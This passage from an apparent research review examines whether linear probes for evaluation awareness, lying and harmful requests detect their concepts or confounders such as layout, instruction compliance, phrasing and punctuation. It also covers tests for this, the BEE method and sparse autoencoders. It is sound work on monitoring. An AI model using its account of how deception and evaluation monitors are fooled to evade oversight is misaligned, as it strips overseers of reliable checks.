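The standard probe followed the layout in all four rows. These results are for layer 24, but the figure for rewritten messages was at least 94% at every layer Devbunova reports. She also rewrote ShareGPT messages in a formal academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. So the probe was responding to layout rather than to formal language.

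In the early rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered the question it had just written, and the standard probe classified only 55 to 70% of these rewrites as evaluation. The share rose to 94 to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers. The answers had hidden part of the dependence, which is a good reason to read generated test texts before relying on them.

The paired probe's improvement is harder to interpret. Both kinds of deployment prompt come from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompts do, so a prompt's source still predicts its label perfectly. Rewriting a message as a multiple-choice question changes its layout but keeps its subject, so the paired probe may have learned to recognize the subjects people typically ask chatbots about. Devbunova tested it on a held-out fifth of the same data, where source also predicts the label.

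MuTual is also a weak stand-in for free-form evaluation, as Devbunova acknowledges. The opening line of a conversation contains little evidence that it belongs to a test, so the standard probe's 0% is not clearly a mistake. The paired probe's 100% may only mean that it learned to recognise MuTual. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. These prompts are phrased like user requests, so the result isn't decisive, but it gives little reason to think the paired probe learned a general concept of being tested.

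The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the standard probe depended on layout, but much weaker evidence that the paired probe detects evaluation. A better experiment would take both contexts from the same source, or each context from several sources.

Another option is to try to remove the source statistically. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), which examines probes for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, recommends predicting the hidden states from format features, subtracting the prediction and training a new probe on what is left. It warns that including the source among those features may also remove genuine signal. When source and label coincide exactly, the subtraction removes every difference between the class means, whether it comes from the source or the concept.

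### The wording of the contrast

Holding the task text constant doesn't remove the problem either, because the researcher still has to choose the words that distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured the effect of this choice. He wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, wrapped identical tasks in them, and computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs in each of ten models. The directions were differences of class means, so the numbers may not carry over exactly to logistic regression.

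Two directions built from different tasks but the same pair of descriptions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When the pairs of descriptions differed, the similarity averaged 0.37. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the descriptions, and almost all the rest depended on the particular description of the evaluation or of ordinary use.

The choice of words can reverse a study's conclusion. Earlier studies used such directions to investigate whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and reached opposite answers. Noël computed the correlation between score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models for each of the 36 directions. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. One description of an evaluation, in which an oversight team watches the session, gave +0.94 when contrasted with a description of an agent halfway through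 a job and −0.82 when contrasted with a description of a private everyday chat. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were largely reproducible on separate halves of the test items, so they were not just noise.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching removes some obvious confounders, but a probe trained on a single wording can't distinguish the concept from other features of that wording. Noël's tasks were identical down to the byte, and most of each direction still depended on the wording around them. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

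### Test sets that reverse the confounder

In a crossed design, the confounder varies independently of the concept. A harsher test keeps only the combinations that contradict the training data, so that all the code is English and all the prose is Spanish. The confounder and the concept are then anti-correlated, so a probe that detects only Spanish has an AUROC of 0.

Testing a probe on data where the confounder's correlation with the label is reversed makes failures easier to interpret. A probe's AUROC can drop to 0.5 for many reasons, including unfamiliar text. An AUROC far below 0.5 on a reasonably large test set means that the probe responds consistently to a feature whose correlation with the label is the reverse of what it was in training.

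von Klinski and colleagues built tests of this kind for eight earlier lie-detection probes, one of which they ran in two versions. They started with role-play. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models questions such as whether the Earth is a globe, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. After filtering and human review, the dataset had 8,916 answers.

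Most of the earlier probes separated true answers from false ones well on Llama, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. However, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore ran a shared-persona test, which places both answers after the character instruction so that a probe can't use the instruction to tell them apart. The test also reverses two other clues, because the false answer is now the one that fits the instruction and the one the model is more likely to write.

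Three smaller tests isolated possible confounders:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a game in which wrong answers earn points and earlier answers were mostly wrong. It then becomes more likely to give another wrong answer than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 is 13, but the instructions leave open whether the answer should reflect this belief.
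- **Compliance.** The instructions demand an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer as "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and for a new one that the researchers trained.

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
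|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with an incentive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
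| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On compliance, eight of the nine earlier versions scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly ranked a false answer in the right brackets as more honest than a true answer in the wrong ones. The ninth scored 0.956, but it barely worked as a lie detector, since it had ranked even the ordinary role-play answers mostly backwards (0.196).

This is unsurprising given the training data of several probes. When the same true statement follows an instruction to be honest in one example and dishonest in another, it complies with the first instruction and violates the second. A probe can learn to separate these examples without detecting whether the statement is true. Yet the probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt did worst on compliance. Its dishonest replies contradicted information in that prompt, which could itself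 have looked like disobedience.

The shared-persona test inserts answers the model would not have written after the test's instruction, and inserted text might confuse any probe. To check this, the researchers placed both answers after the helpful-assistant instruction. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 in the shared-persona test. Both versions contain inserted text, so the poor score must depend on which answer fits the instruction, or on something closely related.

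The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Its main innovation is a set of questions with instructions to answer wrongly. For example, a prompt might contain the instruction "always answer with No", followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction and the model gives it less than 1% probability. When they added such questions to the statements in the first row of the table, leaving out chemical symbols as a topic, the compliance score rose from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975.

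The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three small tests are not very informative, because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The shared-persona result is more informative, since the training data contained no role-play. But that test also reverses likelihood and compliance, so it is not fully independent of the design.

The three tests don't seem to cover everything. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three, but only 0.171 on the shared-persona test. Something the three tests don't cover must have caused the low score, and nobody has identified it. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other features that lie probes have picked up, including negation, writing style and scenarios that merely involve deception.

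The results also differ between models. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama, 0.989 in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4, even though the training data was the same. So a probe that passes a test on one model needs to be tested again on the next. The new probe was the most consistent, with an average of at least 0.900 in every role-play condition, although it fell to 0.693 for the British wizard on Gemma 3.

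Role-play also makes it debatable what a lie detector should detect. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, even if the character would believe it. Someone who wanted to know what the character believes would interpret some of the detector's failures differently. This objection doesn't apply to the compliance test, because it involves no character and the correct answer is clear, as with 7 + 6 = 13.

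### Edited prompts

A researcher can edit existing texts, rather than collect new ones, so that the concept changes and the suspected confounder stays the same. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* with probes for harmful requests. Their main classifier was a support vector machine, which explicitly maximises the margin, rather than a logistic regression. They trained it on the last token's final-layer hidden state, using one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts at a time. It correctly classified over 98% of held-out prompts from the same datasets.

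The researchers then had OpenAI's gpt-4o replace the harmful content of each harmful prompt while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy on these cleaned prompts was only 8 to 37%. Because the cleaned prompts are harmless, low accuracy means that the probe still flagged most of them as harmful. For example, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 20.6% on the cleaned AdvBench prompts, so it flagged 79% of them. The researchers also tried logistic regression and a small neural network on a Gemma model, and accuracy on cleaned prompts was still only about 23 to 30%.

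gpt-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning. The Llama probe flagged only 4% of the rephrased prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing typical of harmful prompts, such as the wording of requests for instructions.

There is strong evidence that the probe depends partly on surface features, but the edits leave two gaps. The researchers didn't test harmful requests in the new phrasing, so we can't tell whether rephrasing helped the probe recognise harmless requests or made it classify every request as harmless. The edits may also have changed more than the content. The researchers told gpt-4o to use harmless words that sound or look like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts are probably odd English, and rephrasing could have removed the oddness along with the typical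 phrasing.

A simpler check is to run the probe on an existing collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. XSTest contains questions such as "How to kill a Python process", and Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80% of its harmless prompts. *Position* (2026) applies the same idea to earlier deception probes, using honest texts that have surface features of deception. The probes often gave high scores to harmless sarcasm and recited falsehoods. These tests reveal false alarms but not misses, so a harm probe also needs testing on dangerous requests written in bland language.

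### Word-count baselines

Another useful check is how well the labels can be predicted without a language model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* makes this comparison fairly by training the same kind of logistic regression on the same data splits, but with word counts in place of hidden states and less weight on words that appear in most prompts. It also tries adjacent word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length as inputs, then compares the probe with the best of these classifiers.

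Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. With single words or pairs of words, it reached 84 to 100% accuracy on their datasets, and usually over 95%. A probe's 98% on the same data is therefore weak evidence that it detects harm. The result doesn't show that the probe relies on vocabulary either, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every example while using different features. Only the edited prompts and XSTest provide evidence about what the probe itself uses.

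Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked language models whether the prompts in Devbunova's four groups were evaluations. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and several evidently based their answers on the layout. The researchers then trained a logistic regression probe on another dataset, which contrasts questions typical of tests with real user requests, and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The rewriting cut the accuracy of one Gemma model's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. Nayan and colleagues infer that the hidden states encode evaluation in a form that persists when the format changes.

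Noël trained a word-count classifier on the original prompts of the same dataset, and its AUROC was 0.993. It associated words such as "choice" and "would" with tests, and words such as "write" and "message" with real requests. A probe trained on these prompts could have learned their vocabulary or subject matter, much of which a paraphrase preserves. It could therefore have scored as highly on the rewritten prompts even if the hidden states didn't represent evaluation. Running the word-count classifier on the rewritten prompts would show how much of the surface difference remained.

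Probes sometimes beat the baselines even when surface cues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to predict which capabilities a query calls for, then tests them on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes got the targeted label right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word counts, word sequences and sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole sentence). They got all three labels right for 60% of the queries, compared with 36 to 39% for the baselines. A lead on these queries is better evidence against dependence on surface cues than a lead on ordinary ones, because the cues favour the wrong answer. The probes could still be using some surface feature that none of the baselines captured.

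### Transfer to another corpus

Testing a probe on data from a different source doesn't require any idea of what the confounder might be. Of the tests so far, only the word-count baseline shares this advantage. The new data will probably lack some of the accidental correlations in the training data, including ones that nobody has noticed.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used this approach to study language proficiency. They had 6,049 learner essays from nine corpora in seven languages, with each essay labelled on the standard European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). They merged the top two levels because C2 essays were rare. They trained logistic regression and four other kinds of probe on hidden states from seven text embedding models.

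They first ran the experiment with all the corpora mixed, holding out 20% of the essays for testing. Then they trained on eight of the nine corpora and tested on the ninth, leaving out each corpus in turn. The baseline was a classifier that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The scores are quadratic weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the true levels and penalise large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

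| | Mixed corpora | Corpus left out |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Logistic regression on Qwen3-8B, best layer | 0.728 | 0.447 |
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

On average, the probes lost about 35% of their score when tested on a new corpus. Their lead over the three surface features, which are simple length measurements, shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of the hidden states' advantage did not carry over.

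The probes could have learned to identify the corpus instead of the level. Only two of the 806 essays in the Italian corpus are above level B1, and only one of the 488 essays in one of the English corpora is below B1. A probe that identifies the corpus from its language or topic can therefore predict the level well. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that the probes did this, and point out that many of the essays answer set exam questions, so the topic may also indicate the level.

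The drop doesn't prove that the probes depend on a confounder, because the corpora also define the levels differently. In one, the label is the level of the course the student was taking, while in another it comes from 37 judges who compared pairs of essays. A probe that had learned one standard perfectly would still lose points under the other. Kappa also tends to be lower when nearly all the essays are at one or two levels, as in the Italian corpus, even if the errors are no larger. The surface baseline lost about 25% of its score, which suggests that some of the probes' loss came from such differences between the corpora.

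A large drop in accuracy on a new dataset can also come from a poorly placed decision threshold. Wang and colleagues trained harm probes on one dataset of forbidden questions, where they reached about 99% accuracy. On HarmBench, the probes caught at most 7.5% of the harmful prompts. The researchers report only accuracy at a fixed threshold, so it is unclear whether the probes also failed to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

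Testing on a single new dataset can make a probe seem to transfer better or worse than it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests ten probes on four benchmarks. One direction, built from contrasting prompts, reached an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark but fell below chance on another, with a median of 0.485. The first benchmark alone would have suggested that this direction transferred well. The best of the ten probes had a median of only 0.661.

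Successful transfer to new data is weak evidence that a probe doesn't depend on a confounder if the old and new data share that confounder. Devbunova notes that earlier evaluation-awareness probes had transferred between datasets, but those datasets rarely separated evaluation from a benchmark layout. A probe that detected only the layout would therefore have transferred just as well.

### What each test requires

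The tests differ in cost, and in whether someone has to think of the confounder first.

| Test | Requirements | Confounder guessed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Spuriousness score | Labels for the confounder, enough minority examples and a clean probe | Yes |
| Crossed design | All four combinations, from comparable sources | Yes |
| Anti-correlated test set | Both crossed cells, with checks that the confounder really is reversed | Yes |
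| Edited texts | Edits that change one feature and leave the others alone | Yes |
| Word-count baseline | The original texts and labels | No |
| Transfer | A new labelled corpus with the same definition of the concept | No |

The most serious limitation is that researchers have to guess what the confounders might be. Devbunova thought of length and layout but apparently not of ShareGPT. A probe can pass every test on a researcher's list and still depend on something that isn't on it, and adding to the list helps only if the new guesses are good.

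The two tests that don't require guessing the confounder are easy enough to run first, but their results are less specific. A strong word-count baseline indicates that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that the probe uses it. When a probe fails to transfer, the cause remains unknown. Both tests can still suggest which confounder to examine next. Noël's word list, for instance, suggests the multiple-choice format, which a researcher could then vary in a crossed design.

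## Naming spurious concepts from a classifier's weights

Most of the tests above need someone to guess the confounder first. A trained classifier's weights could supply the guesses if researchers could translate them into words. This is fairly easy when the classifier's input comes from an encoder, a model that converts a whole text or image into a single vector called an embedding. The encoder can embed the phrase "chest examination" just as it embeds a medical note, so a researcher can compare the phrase's embedding with the weights of a classifier trained on such notes. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison in a method called BEE to look for confounders that nobody has listed.

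### How BEE ranks concepts

The classifier is a linear probe on frozen embeddings, with one weight vector per class. For an input with embedding x, it computes the score wₖ·x for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters, so the classifier is a logistic regression with the weight vector w₁ − w₀.

Păduraru and colleagues start each class's weights at the embedding of the class's name, such as "fire truck". The classifier can therefore sort inputs roughly before training, by assigning each one to the name whose embedding is most similar to its own. Training then moves the weights towards whatever separates the classes in the data. If most photographs of fire trucks also show firefighters, the weights for "fire truck" move towards the embedding of "firefighter" too.

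The next step is to collect candidate concepts. A keyword extractor picks phrases out of the dataset's text, or out of captions that a model writes for its images. A language model then deletes any mention of the classes from each phrase, so when the classes are kinds of bird, "bird sitting on a boat" becomes "boat". WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a gull is a kind of bird, catches obvious class words that the language model missed. The remaining concepts should not be part of any class's definition.

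Writing e(c) for the embedding of concept c, the concept's score for class k is

s(k, c) = wₖ·e(c) − minⱼ wⱼ·e(c)

where the minimum runs over all the classes. The subtraction removes whatever similarity the concept has to every class alike.

Suppose a classifier sorts texts into code, recipes and poems, and all the code has Spanish comments while everything else is in English. The numbers below are invented. The three middle columns show how similar each concept is to each class's trained weights.

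| Concept | Code | Recipes | Poems | Score for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| numbered list | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| weather | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

"Spanish" correctly ranks first. "Numbered list" ranks second, even though it is closer to recipes than to code, because the formula compares code with the least similar class. The research group's walk-through, bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, instead subtracts the highest similarity to any other class, which would give "Spanish" 0.27 and "numbered list" −0.02. This version picks out concepts that belong to one class alone, while the paper's version also picks up concepts that several classes share. With only two classes, both versions rank the suspicious concepts in the same order.

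Finally, BEE smooths the ranked scores, draws a straight line from the first to the last, and cuts the list where the scores fall furthest below the line. For scores of 0.30, 0.28, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 (ignoring the smoothing), the line runs through 0.30, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06. The scores are furthest below it at the third concept, so the rule keeps three concepts. Almost any list has such a point, so the concepts the rule keeps are worth testing but may not be confounders.

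With two classes, the score is closely related to w·δ, the effect of a confounder's shift on the logit. A researcher would need crossed examples to estimate δ, but BEE replaces it with the embedding of the concept's name, so it can work on a dataset with no crossed examples. The method therefore depends on the name's embedding pointing in roughly the direction in which the concept shifts the embedding of a real text.

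BEE scores the final weights rather than the change in them, so a word that was already close to a class's name in the encoder can rank highly even if training didn't bring it closer. Scoring the same concepts with the starting weights would help distinguish such words from those that training did bring closer. Păduraru and colleagues describe making this distinction as an open problem, though they think most of what BEE finds comes from the training data.

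### Results on comments and medical notes

CivilComments contains 1.8 million online comments, which the classifier labels as offensive or non-offensive. Researchers usually measure robustness by worst-group accuracy. They divide the comments into groups by class and by an attribute such as the religion a comment mentions, compute the accuracy in each group and report the lowest.

In the first test, Păduraru and colleagues used the encoder without a trained classifier. They labeled each comment by whether the encoder placed it closer to the word "offensive" or "non-offensive". They then replaced the two words with prompts built from BEE's concepts, such as "an offensive comment about hypocrisy" and "a non-offensive comment about hypocrisy", and gave each comment the class of the closest prompt. This raised worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 53.2% but lowered average accuracy from 80.2% to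 71.0%.

The longer prompts probably help because each concept appears in the prompts for both classes. A comment about hypocrisy then matches both prompts on topic, so its classification depends on the class word. A test on photographs of land birds and waterbirds supports this explanation. Worst-group accuracy was 50.3% when the prompts for both classes included all of BEE's concepts, but 16.7% when each class's prompts included only that class's concepts.

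These results show that the concepts are useful for writing prompts, but they are only indirect evidence about the trained classifier, which was not used in the test. The nine-point drop in average accuracy is also large, although some drop is normal when a classifier stops using a feature that usually predicts the label.

The medical notes, which are chest X-ray reports from the MIMIC-CXR collection, provide more direct evidence. The classifier predicts whether a report contains a finding, and BEE linked "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the "no finding" class. Păduraru and colleagues trace this to how doctors write. Doctors name an illness when they report one, but otherwise often just mention that the examination showed no problems.

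They then added the phrase "chest examination" to every report, which doesn't change whether the report contains a finding. Recall on "no finding" reports rose by 2.1%, and recall on reports with a finding fell by 2.2%. The classifier also labeled a sentence "no finding" even though it stated that both the chest examination and the radiograph had shown signs of disease. The shift in recall is small, and they didn't test another harmless phrase to see how much of it was due to these particular words. Still, the classifier missed more illnesses when reports mentioned the examination, so it was using the wrong evidence.

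A third experiment used the concepts during training. Păduraru and colleagues removed the minority groups from the CivilComments training data, so that no counterexamples remained, and added a penalty for treating a neutral concept as evidence for any class. For a concept c and N classes, the penalty is

R(c) = (τ²/N) Σₖ [wₖ·e(c) − m(c)]²

where m(c) is the concept's average similarity to the classes' weights and τ = 100 is the factor by which the classifier multiplies its scores. The penalty is zero when the concept is equally similar to every class. With two classes whose similarities differ by 0.04, each is 0.02 from the average, so the penalty is 100² × 0.02² = 4. Training adds a tenth of the average penalty over all the concepts to the usual loss.

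| Training on comments without counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.6% | 49.9% |
| GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss | 18.7% | 50.2% |
| Penalty on random neutral concepts | 19.1% | 50.8% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 31.3% | 57.5% |

GroupDRO doesn't help because it can't give more weight to absent groups. The comparison with random concepts matters most because it shows that the gain depends on which concepts BEE chose, not just on adding a penalty. Even so, 31.3% is worse than a coin flip would achieve in that group.

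BEE also works at the much larger scale of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where it started from 368,170 candidate concepts and linked "firemen" to fire trucks. Păduraru and colleagues tested this link by generating 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all of the pictures without firemen but only 5.3% of those with them. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck", although none contained one. Many ImageNet models that other groups had trained from different starting points also recognised the peafowl less often when firemen were present. This is the main reason Păduraru and colleagues attribute the link to the dataset rather than the encoder.

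### Where concept names fall short

BEE's results on text depend on its filter removing every concept that belongs to the class, which is doubtful for CivilComments. The highest-ranked concepts for "offensive" were "hypocrisy", "troll", "silly" and "hate". Calling someone a troll is a common way of being offensive, and a comment full of hate is close to what the label means. A classifier that ignored such words would probably be worse at detecting offensive comments.

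The filter works better for objects than for judgements. WordNet records that a pelican is a bird, so the filter removes "pelican" from a list of neutral concepts for bird photographs. Hate is evidence that a comment is offensive, but it isn't a kind of offensive comment in the way that a pelican is a kind of bird. Labels such as "deceptive" or "harmful" would raise the same problem, and no dictionary specifies which words are part of the concept and which are only associated with it.

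Păduraru and colleagues reply that wrongly admitted concepts were not a problem at scale, because BEE's concepts consistently made the models less reliable in their tests. This is convincing for the peafowl, since no picture contained a fire truck. It is inconclusive for "hate", because adding genuine evidence of offensiveness to a comment should also change the prediction. A person therefore still has to read the list and decide which concepts are spurious.

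BEE can also miss confounders that the texts don't name, because it takes its text concepts from phrases that occur in them. Spanish comments in a program are unlikely to contain the phrase "written in Spanish", and a multiple-choice question doesn't contain the words "multiple-choice layout". Even if someone added "Spanish" to the list by hand, the embedding of that English word might be closer to texts about Spain than to texts in Spanish. BEE should therefore be better at finding topics than language, length, layout or punctuation, which caused many of the problems in the probes described earlier.

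There is a more basic obstacle for probes on a generative language model, because its hidden-state space has no ready-made vectors for concept names. A hidden state saved after running the words "chest examination" through the model would differ from one at the end of a long conversation in many ways unrelated to chests. Comparing it with the probe's weights would reflect all those differences.

### Describing a probe with sparse autoencoder features

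The usual alternative for hidden states is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Its encoder computes a list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero and none of which is negative. Its decoder then approximates the hidden state as

h ≈ d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where d₀ is a constant vector and each dᵢ is a fixed direction. Researchers call each direction, together with its number, a feature. To name a feature, they typically collect the texts on which its number is highest and ask a language model what the texts have in common.

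Putting the sum into the formula for the probe's logit gives

w·h + b ≈ constant + f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

so each active feature adds its own amount to the logit. If a feature for Spanish text has w·d = 0.5 and an activation of 6, it adds 3. The same arithmetic shows how much of the average gap between the classes comes from each feature: multiply w·dᵢ by the difference between the feature's average activation in the two classes. Unlike BEE, this needs no concept names until the end, when someone has to interpret the features with the largest contributions.

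The description is only as accurate as the approximation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the approximation in 2025 with probes for harmful requests. Compared with probes trained on the original hidden states, probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions lost only about 0.002 AUROC on familiar test data but 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data. The reconstructions had left out information that the ordinary probes could use.

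Skipping the arithmetic and putting the probe's weight vector through the encoder as if it were a hidden state gives misleading results, for reasons that Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*. They studied steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Their vector was the average difference between hidden states for answers that accept correction and answers that don't, so it is closely related to a difference-of-means probe.

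The vector was much shorter than a real hidden state, so the encoder's built-in constants mostly determined the output. The most active feature had a value of 95.04, compared with 89.06 for a vector of zeros. Lengthening the vector didn't solve the problem, because the subtraction had removed components that every real hidden state contains and that the encoder relies on.

The encoder also can't return negative numbers, but a direction that separates two classes must point away from some features. Of the features active on either kind of answer, 51.2% were more active on the negative kind. The encoder can replace such a feature with a misleading positive one. For one feature that was active mainly on negative answers, the encoder returned zero. It instead gave a positive value to a feature that pointed nearly the opposite way and was rarely active on either kind of answer. Mayne and colleagues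 suggest decomposing the hidden states of each class before subtracting. Logistic regression weights are also a direction rather than a hidden state, so the same advice should apply to them.

### Full stops, question marks and wrong labels

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested autoencoder features on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the features (typically 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those features alone. These probes did not perform better than ordinary methods with scarce data, wrong labels or unfamiliar text, although the researchers had hoped that using interpretable features would help. Adding the probes to a set of ordinary methods, and choosing whichever did best on validation data,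 slightly lowered the average test score.

The features were more useful for finding faults in the datasets. One dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT, and a single feature separated them with an AUROC of 0.82. This feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then looked at the last token of each text, where their probes read the hidden state. They found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

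An ordinary logistic regression probe led to the same discovery. When the probe for ChatGPT text scored 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of unrelated text, most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation. This check is simple and needs no autoencoder. Because the text comes from elsewhere, the check isn't limited to the combinations in the training data.

The second fault was in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent mistakes were sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. An ordinary probe also flagged that sentence and others such as "Susan hopes herself to sleep". When three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them.

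The autoencoder did better on the sentences with disputed labels, where its single feature agreed with the language models considerably more often than the ordinary probe did. This is probably because the autoencoder learned the feature without using the CoLA labels, while the ordinary probe learned from the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

So ordinary probes could expose both faults too, but the comparison with autoencoder features wasn't blind. Kantamneni and colleagues found the faults with the features and only then showed that they could have found them with an ordinary probe. They also point out that an ordinary probe gives one score that blends everything it uses, whereas separate features can reveal several confounders at once. If a probe used both punctuation and topic, its top-scoring tokens might show only the stronger of the two.

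Smith and colleagues also found a spurious difference in their data while building a probe for harmful requests. The harmful examples came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and questions. One of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to detect question marks, and when they checked, only the harmless set contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this using linear probes alone, though they acknowledge Kantamneni and colleagues' simpler method.

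After they used the autoencoder to help clean up this and other formatting differences, an ordinary probe had a nearly perfect AUROC even on unfamiliar data, and the autoencoder probes did worse. In a comment on their post, Marks says that using a linear probe to spot a spurious correlation is arguably an interpretability technique too. On that view, the useful step is inspecting what a direction responds to, whether it comes from a probe or an autoencoder. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders may be poor for acting on concepts that researchers already know, but good for discovering concepts they don't.

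The descriptions of features need checking, however. The feature that responded to full stops was automatically described as "statistical or numerical data and measurements", which would have led a reader to look for the wrong confounder. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A third, described as relating to mathematical and programming notation, separated the classes almost perfectly in four datasets, apparently because it tracked the length of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found these cases by comparing the descriptions with the tasks and the texts.

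A correct description can also be too broad. One feature described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors" detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase. Someone relying on the description would not have known that the feature, and any probe built on it, depended on the language.

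Confounding can even affect the features themselves, because an autoencoder learns them from data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that simple correlations between underlying features are enough to distort what an autoencoder learns. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical autoencoder trained on text in which gender and profession are correlated. It might learn one feature that links the two, which could behave differently in text where they are not correlated. For the same reason, an autoencoder trained on Spanish code and English prose would be a poor choice for the code probe.

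A feature's absence from the list is also weak evidence that the probe doesn't depend on it. In an artificial test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them, despite accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. If a confounder has no feature of its own, its contribution to the probe's score is split among other features or included in the reconstruction error.

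An autoencoder can help check a dataset even if it was trained on a different model from the one the probe will read. Smith and colleagues suggest checking the dataset with a model that already has good autoencoders, such as Gemma 2, before training a probe on a larger model. A question-mark feature in Gemma 2 can reveal that only the harmless examples contain questions. Researchers still have to test the larger model's probe on harmful questions and harmless instructions to find out whether it relies on question marks.

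## Whether the language model uses what the probe finds

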